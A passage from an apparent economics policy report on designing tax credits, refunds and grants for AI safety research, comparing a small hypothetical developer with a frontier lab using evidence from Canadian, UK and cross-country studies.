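Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give safety research a more hopeful role in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily. Danger begins when the leader's capabilities pass the threshold. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can hold back to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

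Faster safety progress makes restraint stable in more situations, although it never rules out a race entirely. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most capable systems for a while, because a firm that breaks restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. These results differ from Gan's partly because Gan's developers each build up their own safety knowledge and use it to go faster, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's threshold protects both firms, like published research that anyone can use. This is an argument for the publication requirement in the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, despite its drawbacks for the developers that claim the credit.

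In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a threshold. Winning the race has positive expected value below the threshold and negative expected value above it, where firms still race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, and that Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That policy would be hard to combine with a subsidy meant to help new developers enter the frontier race.

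Subsidised testing might not delay an unsafe release either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release a product now or test it first. The firm that releases first gains a larger market share, so both may release too early even if their tests are very accurate. More accurate tests make such a race more likely in some cases and less likely in others. The firms may also wait too long, each hoping to learn from the outcome of the other's release. Choi and colleagues propose liability rules that align a firm's incentives with society's, smaller advantages for the first firm to release, and direct regulation where those are not enough.

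### Firms that build on another company's model

Minnow adapts models that other companies made, so the supply chain in Tsoy's model describes its position better than a race does. If the provider trains its model on n units of safety data, they count only as n^ρ for a particular firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1, because general data suits the firm's work less well than its own data does. The firm then adds

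k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here k_m is the total amount of safety training worth paying for from the firm's point of view. It is higher when accidents cost the firm more and lower when data is expensive. If the provider has already supplied at least that much, the firm adds nothing. Otherwise, it pays for the difference.

Suppose k_m is 100 and the provider's data counts as 50, so each firm adds 50. If a subsidy leads the provider to raise its contribution to 80, each firm cuts its own to 20, and each firm's total stays at 100. The government has paid for training that the firms would have done themselves.

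Paying the firms works better here. If ρ is 0.5 and β, which sets how fast more data reduces accidents, is 1, a 25 percent subsidy raises k_m to about 115. But the subsidy makes the firms' own training cheaper, which makes the provider's training worth less to them, so the provider cuts its contribution from 50 to 37.5. Although the firms' own training rises from 50 to 78, total training rises by only about 15, so only a fifth of the training that the government subsidises is new.

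If the provider's data already counts as 120, the firms add nothing. The same 25 percent subsidy raises their k_m only to 115, so no firm has any safety spending to claim for. The subsidy would have to exceed about 31 percent before any firm responded. A 25 percent subsidy to the provider would raise the total from 120 to about 132. Subsidizing the downstream firms works only if they already invest or the subsidy is large enough to make them start. Otherwise the government should subsidize the provider.

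A provider tends to invest more when many firms use its model, because it can recover part of the benefit from each of them. Firms that put a popular model to common uses are therefore likely to add little safety training of their own. Minnow may have a reason to train the model further itself, because general safety data may help little with one hospital's patients (a low ρ). A subsidy to Minnow could increase that training, while a subsidy to the provider would mostly replace it.

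Tsoy also compares subsidies with fines for accidents. Fines raise safety investment without public money but, like strict rules, reduce profits. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but someone has to pay for them. Since the firms would collectively benefit from more provider training than they get, Tsoy suggests recovering part of a provider subsidy through taxes on the companies involved.

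*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) contains the earlier model in which weak rules could lower safety investment. Tsoy attributes the different result to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

Tsoy's results exclude the catastrophes that most worry the race modellers, and they assume that regulators enforce safety rules perfectly. The model also makes each firm's safety spending independent of its competitors', so it cannot reproduce the corner-cutting in the race models. Because downstream firms are identical, the model cannot show whether a company with 25 staff would respond to a subsidy the same way as an airline using the same chatbot.

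## Developers with no tax to pay

Minnow has no tax bill, so an ordinary credit of $250,000 on its safety work is worth nothing to it this year.

Most tax systems let a company keep an unused credit and subtract it from a later bill, which is known as carrying the credit forward. US companies can carry the federal research credit forward for up to 20 years. To a company planning its budget, the postponed credit is worth

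C × p / (1 + r)^t

where C is the credit, t is the number of years until the company owes enough tax to use it, r is the yearly return its investors expect, and p is the chance that it ever gets that far. Suppose Minnow budgets its safety work in January, expects to owe enough tax six years later, and has investors who expect 15 percent a year. The $250,000 is then worth about $108,000, even if success is certain. If Minnow has only an even chance of becoming profitable, the figure drops to $54,000, and the 25 percent credit affects its plans like a credit of about 5 percent.

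Past losses can make the wait longer. US companies can use them to offset up to 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. If Minnow has built up $10 million of losses by the time it earns its first $1 million profit, those losses offset $800,000 of it. The tax on the remaining $200,000 is $42,000, so at that level of profit Minnow needs about six years to use one year's credit.

The immediate deduction for research that Congress restored in 2025 also leaves more companies with no tax bill. Under the old five-year rule, a firm with $5 million of revenue and $5 million of research salaries could deduct only $500,000 in the first year, so it owed $945,000 in tax, which a credit could reduce. Now it can deduct the full $5 million and owes nothing. The firm is better off, but a safety credit would give it no immediate benefit.

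### Frontier developers that lose money

Some of the richest AI companies are in Minnow's position. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion and spent $19.18 billion on research and development, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. Taxable income is calculated differently from the profit or loss in company accounts, but with losses that large OpenAI probably owes little or no federal tax on profits.

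Anthropic is closer to profit. Jin puts its third-quarter operating loss at $567 million, on revenue of $17 billion. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter and held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. With that much cash, it can easily wait for a credit, but waiting reduces the credit's value. If Anthropic discounts at 8 percent and first uses the credit after two years, a credit of 25 cents on the dollar is worth about 21 cents today. If OpenAI discounts at 10 percent and waits five years, the same credit is worth about 16 cents.

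Google and Meta can use the full 25 cents at once, because their AI teams belong to highly profitable companies with large tax bills. At an elasticity of one, the full credit would raise a developer's safety spending by a third, while OpenAI's postponed credit would raise its spending by about 18 percent. The credit could therefore give established technology companies a competitive advantage that legislators did not intend.

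A cash refund would remove the difference, but it could be expensive. Anthropic reported using 6 percent of its research computing for its own safety work. If OpenAI had spent the same share of its 2025 research budget on safety, a 25 percent credit would have come to about $288 million, more than 1,100 times Minnow's credit.

### Ways to pay sooner

With a refundable credit, the government pays Minnow the $250,000 in cash. Minnow still has to spend its $1 million first, file a tax return the following spring and wait for the payment. If the money arrives in the middle of that year, 18 months after Minnow sets its budget, it is worth about $203,000 at the time Minnow decides whether to do the work.

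Another remedy is to let the company use the credit against a tax it does owe. American employers pay 6.2 percent of wages for Social Security, up to a yearly maximum per worker, and 1.45 percent for Medicare, whether or not they make a profit. Since 2016, small young companies have been able to use part of the federal research credit against these payroll taxes. The limit was $250,000 a year until 2022 and is now $500,000, according to the IRS's *Qualified small business payroll tax credit for increasing research activities*. The offset does not cover safety spending as such, so Congress would have to extend it to a safety credit.

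If Minnow's 25 staff earn $150,000 each, it owes about $72,000 in payroll taxes a quarter. It can start using the offset in the first quarter that begins after it files its income tax return. If it files in April, the savings start in July, and it uses up the $250,000 the following spring. That makes the offset worth about $191,000, slightly less than the refund.

The company must also be young. According to *Controls for the Qualified Small Business Payroll Tax Credit Were Updated* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, a company qualifies only if it has gross receipts below $5 million in the year of the claim and had none before the five-year period ending with that year. OpenAI does not qualify because its revenue is too high. A developer that made its first sale in 2022 could use the offset for 2026 but not for 2027, even if it was still losing money.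 A $10,000 pilot project for one customer would count as a first sale.

Employers claimed $382 million through the offset for 2023, or about $33,000 per quarterly return. Of nearly 2,000 claimants whose electronic returns TIGTA examined, only four had a credit above $250,000. The older research credit is too small for most start-ups to need the higher limit. At the 6 percent rate for firms without a research history, a company has to spend more than $4 million on research to earn $250,000, while a 25 percent safety credit would yield the same amount on $1 million of spending.

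A transferable credit is one that a company can sell to another taxpayer. The United States has allowed this for several clean-energy credits since 2023. If a profitable company buys Minnow's $250,000 credit at 90 cents on the dollar and Minnow spends $15,000 on a lawyer and a broker, Minnow keeps $210,000. That is worth about $170,000 to Minnow if the money arrives when a refund would. The government gives up the full $250,000, of which $40,000 goes to the buyer and the advisers.

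Part of the buyer's discount covers the risk that the tax agency later rejects the credit. For a wind farm that risk is fairly small, because a meter records the electricity it generates. A buyer of Minnow's credit would have to judge whether watching a hospital chatbot for errors counts as safety research, and would probably want a bigger discount. OpenAI would also have to deal with uncertainty over what counts as safety research, but $15,000 in fees would hardly matter on a $288 million sale.

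A government could also pay a grant in advance. If Minnow receives $250,000 in January, it has the money before it hires anyone, and the grant is worth its full amount. But Minnow has to win the grant, and if officials fund one application in four, applying is worth $62,500 on average, before the cost of writing the application.

The table compares the remedies for Minnow, valuing each payment in the January when it sets its budget and assuming a 15 percent return.

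| Design | Minnow receives | When | Value in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit carried forward | $250,000 | Six years later, if profitable | $108,000 |
| Sale to another company | $210,000 | 18 months later | $170,000 |
| Payroll tax offset | $250,000 | 18 to 28 months later | $191,000 |
| Cash refund | $250,000 | 18 months later | $203,000 |
| Grant in advance | $250,000 | At once, if it wins | $250,000 |

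### Canada's larger refunds

Canada offers the best evidence on how small firms respond to refunds. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2014), in *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, studied a 2004 reform using tax records from 7,239 firms, which had average revenue of about C$1.2 million.

Every company that did research in Canada could claim a 20 percent credit against its tax. Small private companies under Canadian control earned 35 percent on spending up to a limit, and the government would pay that credit in cash. Before the reform, the limit was $2 million for a company with taxable income of up to $200,000 in the previous year. It fell by $10 for every dollar of income above that, reaching zero at $400,000. The reform raised both income thresholds by $100,000, so a company that had earned $300,000 the year before could now claim the 35 percent rate on up to $2 million of research instead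 of $1 million.

Agrawal and colleagues compared companies in the income range that the reform affected with companies below it, before and after 2004. Research spending rose by 17 percent more in the affected group, and the two groups' spending had not been diverging before the reform. The estimated effect grew from 7 percent in 2004 to between 19 and 23 percent in the next three years, so an evaluation of a safety credit based only on its first year would probably underestimate the credit.

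Companies with no tax to pay in the current year responded more. Agrawal and colleagues describe the effect on them as roughly twice as large, but their estimates differ by more than that, at about 20 percent for these companies and 4 percent for those that owed tax. The margins of error are wide, and the 4 percent estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Much of the gap may come from how the credit was calculated. A taxpaying company that had passed its old limit still earned 20 cents on each extra dollar, so the 35 percent rate gave it 15 cents more. A company with no tax to pay usually earned nothing that year on spending beyond the limit, so it gained the full 35 cents. The company with no tax to pay would therefore have responded about twice as strongly even if it was no more sensitive to price. This supports paying the credit in cash, because such companies could make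 little immediate use of the 20 percent credit, but the study doesn't directly compare a refund with a credit carried forward.

The result also applies less directly to Minnow. The reform affected only companies that had earned more than $200,000 the year before, so the ones with no tax to pay had recently been profitable. A start-up that had never made a profit already had the full $2 million limit and gained nothing from the change. The study therefore cannot show how much of such a start-up's research depended on its refund.

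Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the elasticity is between 0.7 and 4.6, depending on how many companies the old limit constrained. If Minnow's response lay in that range, a 25 percent refundable credit would produce between about $0.74 and $2.90 of new safety work per dollar of credit. The upper figure is based on the assumption that the reform affected only the 11 percent of companies whose research spending exceeded the old limit. Companies below the limit also raised their spending, so the true figure is probably well below $2.90.

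Spending on outside research contracts rose by 34 percent and spending on research wages by 11 percent. The average company in the study paid about $55,000 a year in research wages, roughly one engineer's salary. A fifth more money would not have been enough to hire another engineer, but it could have paid for a small contract. Contracts are also easier to document in a claim, which may explain part of the difference. Minnow might also use a refund to pay an outside team to attack its model before it hired a permanent safety engineer.

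Agrawal and colleagues looked for relabelling by checking whether affected companies' other investment fell as their research spending rose, and it did not. This check would catch a company that reclassified equipment as research, but would miss one that began recording ordinary programming hours as research. That gap matters here because most of small firms' AI safety spending is on salaries.

### Grants before the work

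Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy's small-business research program. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and Howell compared firms just above the cutoff for an award with firms just below it. A first-stage award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from about 10 to 19 percent, and increased its patenting and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms that had more trouble raising money. Second-stage awards of about $1 million had much smaller effects.

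Howell concludes that the small awards helped mainly by paying for prototypes, which let firms show that a technology worked. A better battery prototype can win over an investor. Minnow's tests for errors in a hospital chatbot might do the same if hospitals demand them, but research on preventing a catastrophe would rarely help Minnow raise its next round. The study also measures how well firms did after the award, not how much of the research they would have done without it. It is stronger evidence for small grants to young firms than for safety grants.

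### A Russian proposal that misses software companies

A company can also owe no tax because the government has already exempted it. CNews' *Власти собираются ввести льготы для разработчиков ИИ* (2026) describes measures for developers of Russian foundation models that the country's technology industry proposed to the digital ministry in July 2026. The measures would run into this problem. They would pay for building models and aren't tied to safety, but a safety credit could fail in the same way.

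The largest item is a "regional investment deduction" of up to 20 billion rubles per company until 2030. It directly reduces the regional part of a company's profit tax, so it works like a credit despite its name. A company would have to invest at least five times the amount it deducted, which limits the benefit to 20 percent of its investment.

According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, accredited software companies pay no regional profit tax from 2025 to 2030 and only 5 percent to the federal government. Specialist AI developers would therefore have nothing to subtract the deduction from, and the benefit would go to banks, retailers and industrial companies that build models for their own use. Carrying the deduction forward would not help much, since the zero rate and the proposed limit both run until 2030. An industry source cited by Inc. Russia says only companies with taxable profits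 in the hundreds of billions of rubles could use the full amount.

The industry also wants to let companies deduct three times the cost of building a model when they calculate taxable profit. It estimates this would recover up to half of the investment. That estimate holds at a 25 percent tax rate, where the two extra rubles of deductions for each ruble spent save 50 kopecks. An accredited software company paying 5 percent would save 10 kopecks, and a company with no profit would save nothing that year.

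A proposed cut in social contributions, the Russian payroll tax, would reach developers without profits. The rate would be 7.6 percent for organizations that develop and distribute AI models, and zero for some companies in a model developer's group. The American offset depends on a company's research spending, but the Russian cut would lower the cost of employing staff, whatever they work on.

Russian officials are also considering a cash scheme in which the state would repay developers for discounts to small businesses, covering up to 100 percent of the price in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. Developers could benefit without making a profit, but Inc. Russia describes how suppliers could abuse the scheme by raising a price before discounting it or adding a token AI feature to an ordinary service. The government had approved none of these measures when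 the reports appeared.

### Cost and fraud

A refundable credit can cost the government less than a credit carried forward that is worth the same to the developer. This can happen when the developer discounts future money more heavily than the government does, even though the government pays refunds at once and also pays companies that will never make a profit. If the government can borrow at 4 percent, a $250,000 credit that Minnow uses after six years costs the public about $198,000 in today's money and is worth $108,000 to Minnow. A refundable credit of about 13 percent would be worth the same to Minnow and cost the public about $126,000. This assumes that Minnow becomes profitable. If it fails, the credit carried forward costs nothing, but the government has already paid the refund. Any research that Minnow published would remain.

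The cost of refunds is harder to justify for frontier developers. One way to contain it is to limit the spending that qualifies for a full refund, as Canada does at $2 million. With a 25 percent rate, the same limit in US dollars would cap each company's refund at $500,000, the current maximum for the American payroll offset. The limit would not reduce Minnow's refund, but OpenAI would reach it almost immediately, and after that the postponed credit would be its only incentive to spend more on safety. A government that wanted refunds to influence OpenAI's additional spending would have to accept refunds in the hundreds of millions, or pay them only on increases in spending, which would bring baseline problems.

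Refunds also attract fraud, because they can pay a company that has never earned anything, whereas a false claim for an ordinary credit is worthless without a tax bill to reduce. Britain's small-firm relief, which pays cash to loss-making companies, lost about a quarter of its money to error and fraud in 2020–21. A payroll offset is less open to fraud, since a false claimant needs real staff and payroll taxes.

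Even so, some American companies get the offset without qualifying for it. TIGTA checked nearly 7,300 returns for 2023 and found 40 companies whose receipts were too high. The IRS had allowed them $3.1 million in credits, of which they had already used $1.4 million. These were only about half a percent of the companies, but the auditors tested only the receipts rule, not whether the research was genuine. The IRS still had no process for catching these claims, although TIGTA had recommended one in 2018 and the receipts appear on the companies' own tax returns. Deciding whether Minnow's chatbot tests are safety work is much harder than checking a company's receipts against a limit.

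Money is also hard to recover from a small company. If the IRS rejects Minnow's refund two years later, Minnow may have spent the cash or closed. With a transferable credit, the law has to specify whether the buyer or Minnow repays, and buyers who carry that risk will pay less. An advance grant is the riskiest for the government, which pays before anyone has done any work. Paying in installments reduces that risk and costs Minnow little. If Minnow received half the $250,000 in January and half at the end of the year, the grant would still be worth about $234,000 to it, more than any of the credits.

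## Which developers respond, by size

A government with a fixed budget for safety subsidies has to decide which developers get the money, a decision economists call targeting. For AI, it depends on whose safety spending rises most when safety work becomes cheaper, and on whose safety work matters most to everyone else. Minnow might spend much more on safety if it got a credit, but its model serves only one hospital. Matrix, whose models could do far more damage, might take the money without increasing its safety spending.

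The value of a credit is the product of the two:

harm prevented per dollar of credit = extra spending per dollar of credit × harm prevented per extra dollar of spending

Researchers can estimate the first factor from tax records, at least for ordinary research. Nobody has measured the second for AI developers, but estimates of the first show how large the second would need to be.

### The UK doubles its size limits

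The UK let companies deduct more than the full cost of their research from taxable profit, with better terms for small and medium-sized companies. In August 2008 the government raised the limits for the better terms from 249 staff, €50 million of sales and €43 million of assets to 499 staff, €100 million and €86 million. It also raised the extra deduction from 50 to 75 percent of research spending for companies within the limits, and from 25 to 30 percent for large ones. Only companies within the limits could take the relief in cash if they made a loss.

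Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies just below and just above the new asset limit. A company with €85 million of assets is much like one with €87 million, except that it is more likely to get the better terms. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, fails if companies can choose their side of the limit, so the study sorted them by their assets in 2007, before the new limits took effect. Those figures still affected a company's category in 2009, because a company changed category only after two consecutive years on the other side of the limits.

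From 2009 to 2011, companies with assets just below the line spent £63,387 a year more on research than companies just above it. The average before the change was only about £74,000 because most companies in the sample did no research. The gap understates the effect of the relief because having assets just below the line raised a company's chance of getting the better terms by only about 35 percentage points. Staff and sales also counted, and companies grew or shrank after 2007. Dividing £63,387 by 0.353 gives an effect of roughly £180,000 a year for a company that got the better terms.

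Spending therefore rose from £74,000 to about £254,000, an increase of 110 percent measured against the midpoint of the two figures. On the same measure, the better terms cut the after-tax cost of research by 27 percent, so the elasticity is about 4.1. The margin of error is wide, and the data rule out only values below 1.4. If Minnow responded like these companies, a 25 percent credit paid in cash would produce between $1.33 and $2.77 of new safety work per dollar.

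Some of the extra research could have been other spending relabelled as research, but patents also rose, and relabelling salaries doesn't produce patents. The increase lasted until at least 2015, and the additional patents were no worse than the others by measures such as later citations. These results are reassuring about companies with tens of millions of euros in assets, but much less so about tiny claimants, where HMRC's later audits found the worst errors.

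The companies that responded were mostly short of cash. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues ranked industries by how much cash their companies typically hold relative to their capital. The relief significantly raised research and patenting in industries with little cash, but had no significant effect in the others. A company short of cash may have projects it expects to be profitable but cannot fund, because a bank will not accept engineers' salaries as security for a loan. The reform also arrived during the 2008 financial crisis, when credit was unusually scarce, although its effects outlasted the crisis.

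The relief mainly led companies that already did research to do more of it. It did not detectably increase the number of companies doing research. A safety credit might therefore enlarge Minnow's existing safety work without persuading a developer that does none to hire its first safety engineer.

In technologies with fewer than about 200 companies, patenting also rose at other companies working on similar inventions, by a fifth to two-fifths as much as at the company that did the extra research. The study found no such effect in larger fields. AI safety is a small field, so Minnow's work might help others in the same way if Minnow published its findings.

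Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also calculate that large UK companies did £1.90 of extra research for each pound of relief. That figure assumes an elasticity of 1.4, the lowest value consistent with the data on mid-sized companies. The researchers warn against extending their results to companies of every size, and the best evidence on large firms suggests a much weaker response.

### Nineteen countries compared

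Studies of individual firms tend to find elasticities between 1.5 and 4, while studies that compare whole countries find about 0.5. (Economists often write these as negative numbers, because spending rises when the price falls.) In *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the gap by linking research surveys to tax records on about 35,000 firms a year between 2000 and 2021. The data cover 19 countries, not including the United States.

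Firms' tax records are confidential and cannot leave their country, so the researchers ran the same code on each country's records and pooled the results for groups of firms, such as small Norwegian software firms. Small firms had 10 to 49 staff, medium firms 50 to 249, and large firms 250 or more. The main estimates use 14 of the countries. Eleven have tax relief and the necessary records, and the other three have no relief, which helps to show how research spending changed without it.

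A firm's tax price depends partly on its own choices. If relief stops at a ceiling, a firm that spends past the ceiling faces a higher price for its next dollar, so a simple comparison could wrongly suggest that higher prices lead firms to spend more. The study therefore applied each year's new rules to what firms had spent under the old ones, so that the price changed only when the law changed. It then checked whether a group's research rose more after a price cut than research in the same industry and size class elsewhere.

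Using the traditional method, which assumes one typical large firm per industry and that every eligible firm claims, Appelt and colleagues get an elasticity of 0.42, close to the estimates in older country studies. Giving each size class equal weight raises it to 0.54, and modelling the rules that each firm faced raises it to 0.60. The biggest jump, to 0.98, comes from counting relief only where firms received it. In the average group with relief on offer, fewer than half of the firms that did research got any. Assuming that they all did means averaging the response over many firms whose research costs never changed.

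Even the 0.98 estimate combines firms that respond very differently. The table gives separate estimates by size and research intensity, where high intensity means an above-median share of staff in research. The shares of spending and relief are for 2019 or the nearest available year. The last column applies the extra-spending formula to a 25 percent credit.

| Firms | Share of research spending | Share of tax relief | Elasticity | New research per dollar of credit |
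|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, low intensity | 4% | 7% | 1.32 | $1.26 |
| Small, high intensity | 8% | 14% | 1.25 | $1.21 |
| Medium, low intensity | 6% | 9% | 1.31 | $1.25 |
| Medium, high intensity | 14% | 19% | 0.74 | $0.77 |
| Large, low intensity | 16% | 16% | 0.73 | $0.76 |
| Large, high intensity | 53% | 36% | About 0 | About 0 |

Large research-intensive firms do more than half of the research and receive more than a third of the relief, but they barely respond to it. Weighting the last column by each group's share of relief gives an average of about 64 cents of new research per dollar of relief. Appelt and colleagues estimate the average at about 60 cents and the elasticity of total research at about 0.5, so their result for whole economies is close to the older result. Firm-level studies find a larger response because most of the firms they cover are small or medium-sized.

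The paper is inconsistent about how much research intensity matters. In its introduction, the elasticity is above 1.5 for small and medium firms with low research intensity, and lower by 1.1 for large firms and by 0.8 for research-intensive ones. In its results, those reductions are 0.94 and 0.41 when the model assumes that research intensity has the same effect at every firm size. When the effect can vary with size, as in the table above, research intensity makes almost no difference among small firms. In every version, large research-intensive firms respond very little.

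Appelt and colleagues allowed for gradual changes in spending and found that large firms adjust more slowly, but their long-run response was still not distinguishable from zero. Financing explains more of the difference between large and small firms than slow adjustment does. Both responded about equally in their spending on research machinery and buildings, which a lender can seize if a loan goes bad, and the difference appeared in salaries and materials, which a lender can't seize. Groups with younger firms also responded more strongly, by about 0.5.

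### Minnow, Matrix and the same ten million dollars

With 25 staff, most of whom presumably do technical work, Minnow is a small research-intensive firm. At an elasticity of 1.25, about $302,000 of its $1 million of safety spending would be new, and the credit would cost the government $250,000. The introduction's figures imply an elasticity of about 0.7 for Minnow, at which only $182,000 would be new, or 73 cents per dollar of credit. The estimates in the results section are more reliable because they come directly from the data.

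Both calculations assume that Minnow has the credit when it sets its budget. A refund that arrives 18 months later affects its plans like an immediate credit of about 20 percent. At the higher elasticity, new spending would then be about $247,000, or just under $1 for each dollar refunded.

Matrix belongs in the bottom row. Estimates for firms like it range from an elasticity of about 0.12 to a small one with the wrong sign. At 0.12, about $1.3 million of its $40 million would be new, and the government would have paid $10 million to get it.

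The same $10 million would cover credits for forty developers like Minnow, which together would do about $12.1 million of new safety work. To justify paying Matrix instead, an extra dollar of its safety work would have to prevent about nine times as much harm as an extra dollar of Minnow's.

That ratio is conceivable. If Matrix's model could help an attacker disable a power grid, a test that catches the problem might be worth more than years of work on hospital chatbots. But Matrix has already spent nearly $40 million and has presumably run the most obvious tests, while Minnow may still be missing basic checks. The answer also depends on the harm, since the largest developers can do little about how a hospital's staff rely on Minnow's product. And if the credit doesn't lead Matrix to spend any more on safety, it buys no extra safety work there, even if that work would be a thousand times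 as valuable as Minnow's.

### Total research and safety research

The UK and 19-country studies measured total research, but a safety credit could also work by moving money from capability work to safety work.

Suppose Matrix spends $640 million on other research and $40 million on safety, the same sixteen-to-one ratio as in Anthropic's computing power. If a credit leads it to move 1 percent of the $640 million, or $6.4 million, into safety, safety spending rises by 16 percent and total research does not change. A study of total research would show no response, even though the elasticity of safety spending would be about 0.5 and each dollar of credit would have produced about 55 cents of new safety work.

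The near-zero estimate for large firms therefore neither supports nor contradicts Arbel's claim that a credit can change where a rich company puts its next team of engineers. The rare-disease drug credit cannot settle the question either, because it came with market exclusivity.

Matrix could also respond less than that example suggests. Appelt and colleagues think research-intensive firms respond less because research is central to their business and they cannot easily replace it with technology bought from others. Capability research matters most to a frontier developer's business. If Matrix protects that budget and its total research spending barely grows, its safety spending can grow only a little.

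For Minnow the estimate may be too high. If small firms respond strongly because they are short of cash, part of the refund's effect comes from the cash itself, which Minnow can spend on anything. A 25 percent credit still makes safety work cheaper than product work, but a firm with a few months of funding left will probably put some of the refund into the product. If only half of the estimated $302,000 went to safety, each dollar of credit would buy about 60 cents of new safety work. That is close to the result for Matrix if it moves 1 percent of its other research, and it would remove most of the advantage of paying small developers.

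Neither invented company fits the data perfectly. The 19-country study leaves out firms with fewer than 10 staff, which would exclude many young AI developers. Its large-firm category starts at 250 staff, whereas frontier developers employ thousands. The study also assumes that every firm has enough profit to use its relief. For firms that did not, the price of research fell by less than the study calculated, so they may have been more sensitive to price than the estimates imply.

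### Where to draw the line

To favor small or large developers, a government has to define "small." If it counts staff or sales, a laboratory with 40 staff, no product and $2 billion from investors would look much like Minnow, although it could train a far more powerful model.

Staff numbers are easy to check against payroll records and indicate fairly well which ordinary firms are short of cash. The 19-country study relied on them. But they are a poor guide to what an AI developer can do, because most of its capability may come from rented chips, and it can hire contractors to stay under a staff limit.

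Revenue measures how much customers pay a company, and roughly how many it reaches, but it doesn't capture the size of a lab with no product. Lawmakers have used revenue thresholds to spare small companies from the heaviest duties. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest requirements for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure.

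An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training, and the total number of operations is the usual measure of training compute. Training compute tracks how capable a model is, and so how much harm it could do, better than the developer's staff or revenue does. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. But training compute is a poor guide to whether a developer needs money. It is also very low for a company like Minnow, which adapts a model that somebody else trained.

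Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that new federal duties apply to developers whose models took more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In October the company circulated a draft bill. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the cutoff, and that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

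Sacks has a point about any rule based on compute alone. A fixed number of operations gets cheaper every year, so more start-ups will pass the threshold. The money test in Anthropic's June proposal would solve most of this problem, because a start-up that trained a model above the threshold would remain exempt until it had very large revenue or a very large research budget. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the October bill was in line with the June proposal. If the bill keeps both tests, Sacks's objection applies mainly to companies that are no longer small.

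Compute thresholds can also become too high over time. Developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, and a threshold of 10^25 would then miss them. Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with tests of what models can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If small developers could build dangerous systems, the safety work of a company like Minnow would matter more, which would also change how subsidies should be targeted.

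A credit that copies a regulation's threshold and is available only above 10^25 training operations would partly pay developers to do what the law already requires. It would also reward training a bigger model. For example, a developer planning a run of 8 × 10^24 operations with $4 million of safety spending could gain a $1 million credit by making the run just over a quarter larger.

A cap per firm avoids the need to classify firms by size. Every developer gets the credit on its first million or two of safety spending and nothing, or a lower rate, after that. In 2017, Sweden gave a 10 percent credit on research spending up to about €270,000. That worked out at 7 percent on each additional krona for the average small firm and 4 percent for the average large one. France paid 30 percent on the first €100 million and 5 percent beyond it, a threshold so high that it affected very few firms.

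Appelt and colleagues calculate that each dollar of relief produces 35 to 80 cents of new research, depending on which of 11 countries is considered. The figures are highest in countries with tight caps, such as Norway and Sweden, or better rates for smaller firms, such as Australia. The calculation applies the same elasticities to every country and varies only the mix of firms receiving relief and the generosity of the schemes, so these differences are not separate evidence that caps work.

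Suppose the market consists of Matrix and forty Minnows. An uncapped 25 percent credit costs $20 million and produces at most about $13.4 million of new safety work, or 67 cents per dollar of credit. If only the first $1 million of each developer's spending qualifies, the cost falls to $10.25 million, but new safety work falls only to about $12.1 million, or $1.18 per dollar. The government could use the savings to offer a higher rate below the cap.

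With the cap, the credit no longer encourages Matrix to do more safety work. The loss is small if Matrix would not have responded anyway, but larger if it can easily shift money into safety. At an elasticity of 0.5, the uncapped credit would have produced $5.4 million of new safety work there. A lower rate above the cap would keep part of that. With 25 percent on the first $2 million and 5 percent on the rest, Matrix would receive $2.4 million and do about $1 million of new safety work. This is less new work per dollar than under the full credit, because the payment on the first $2 million goes almost entirely to work Matrix would have done anyway.

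### Firms that stop just below the limit

A limit on subsidized spending gives some firms a reason to stay under it, and economists call the resulting cluster of firms bunching. Canada's 35 percent credit stopped at a spending limit, so research beyond that point cost firms more. In *Online Appendix*, the supplement to their study of the Canadian refunds, Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2019) counted the firms spending just below and just above the limit. Before the 2004 reform, few of the firms that would later qualify for the higher limit spent anywhere near it. Afterwards more did, and their number dropped sharply just past the limit. They take this as a sign that firms knew about the change and adjusted their budgets to it.

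They explain it with a model in which a firm that spends x on research gains

η × x^θ

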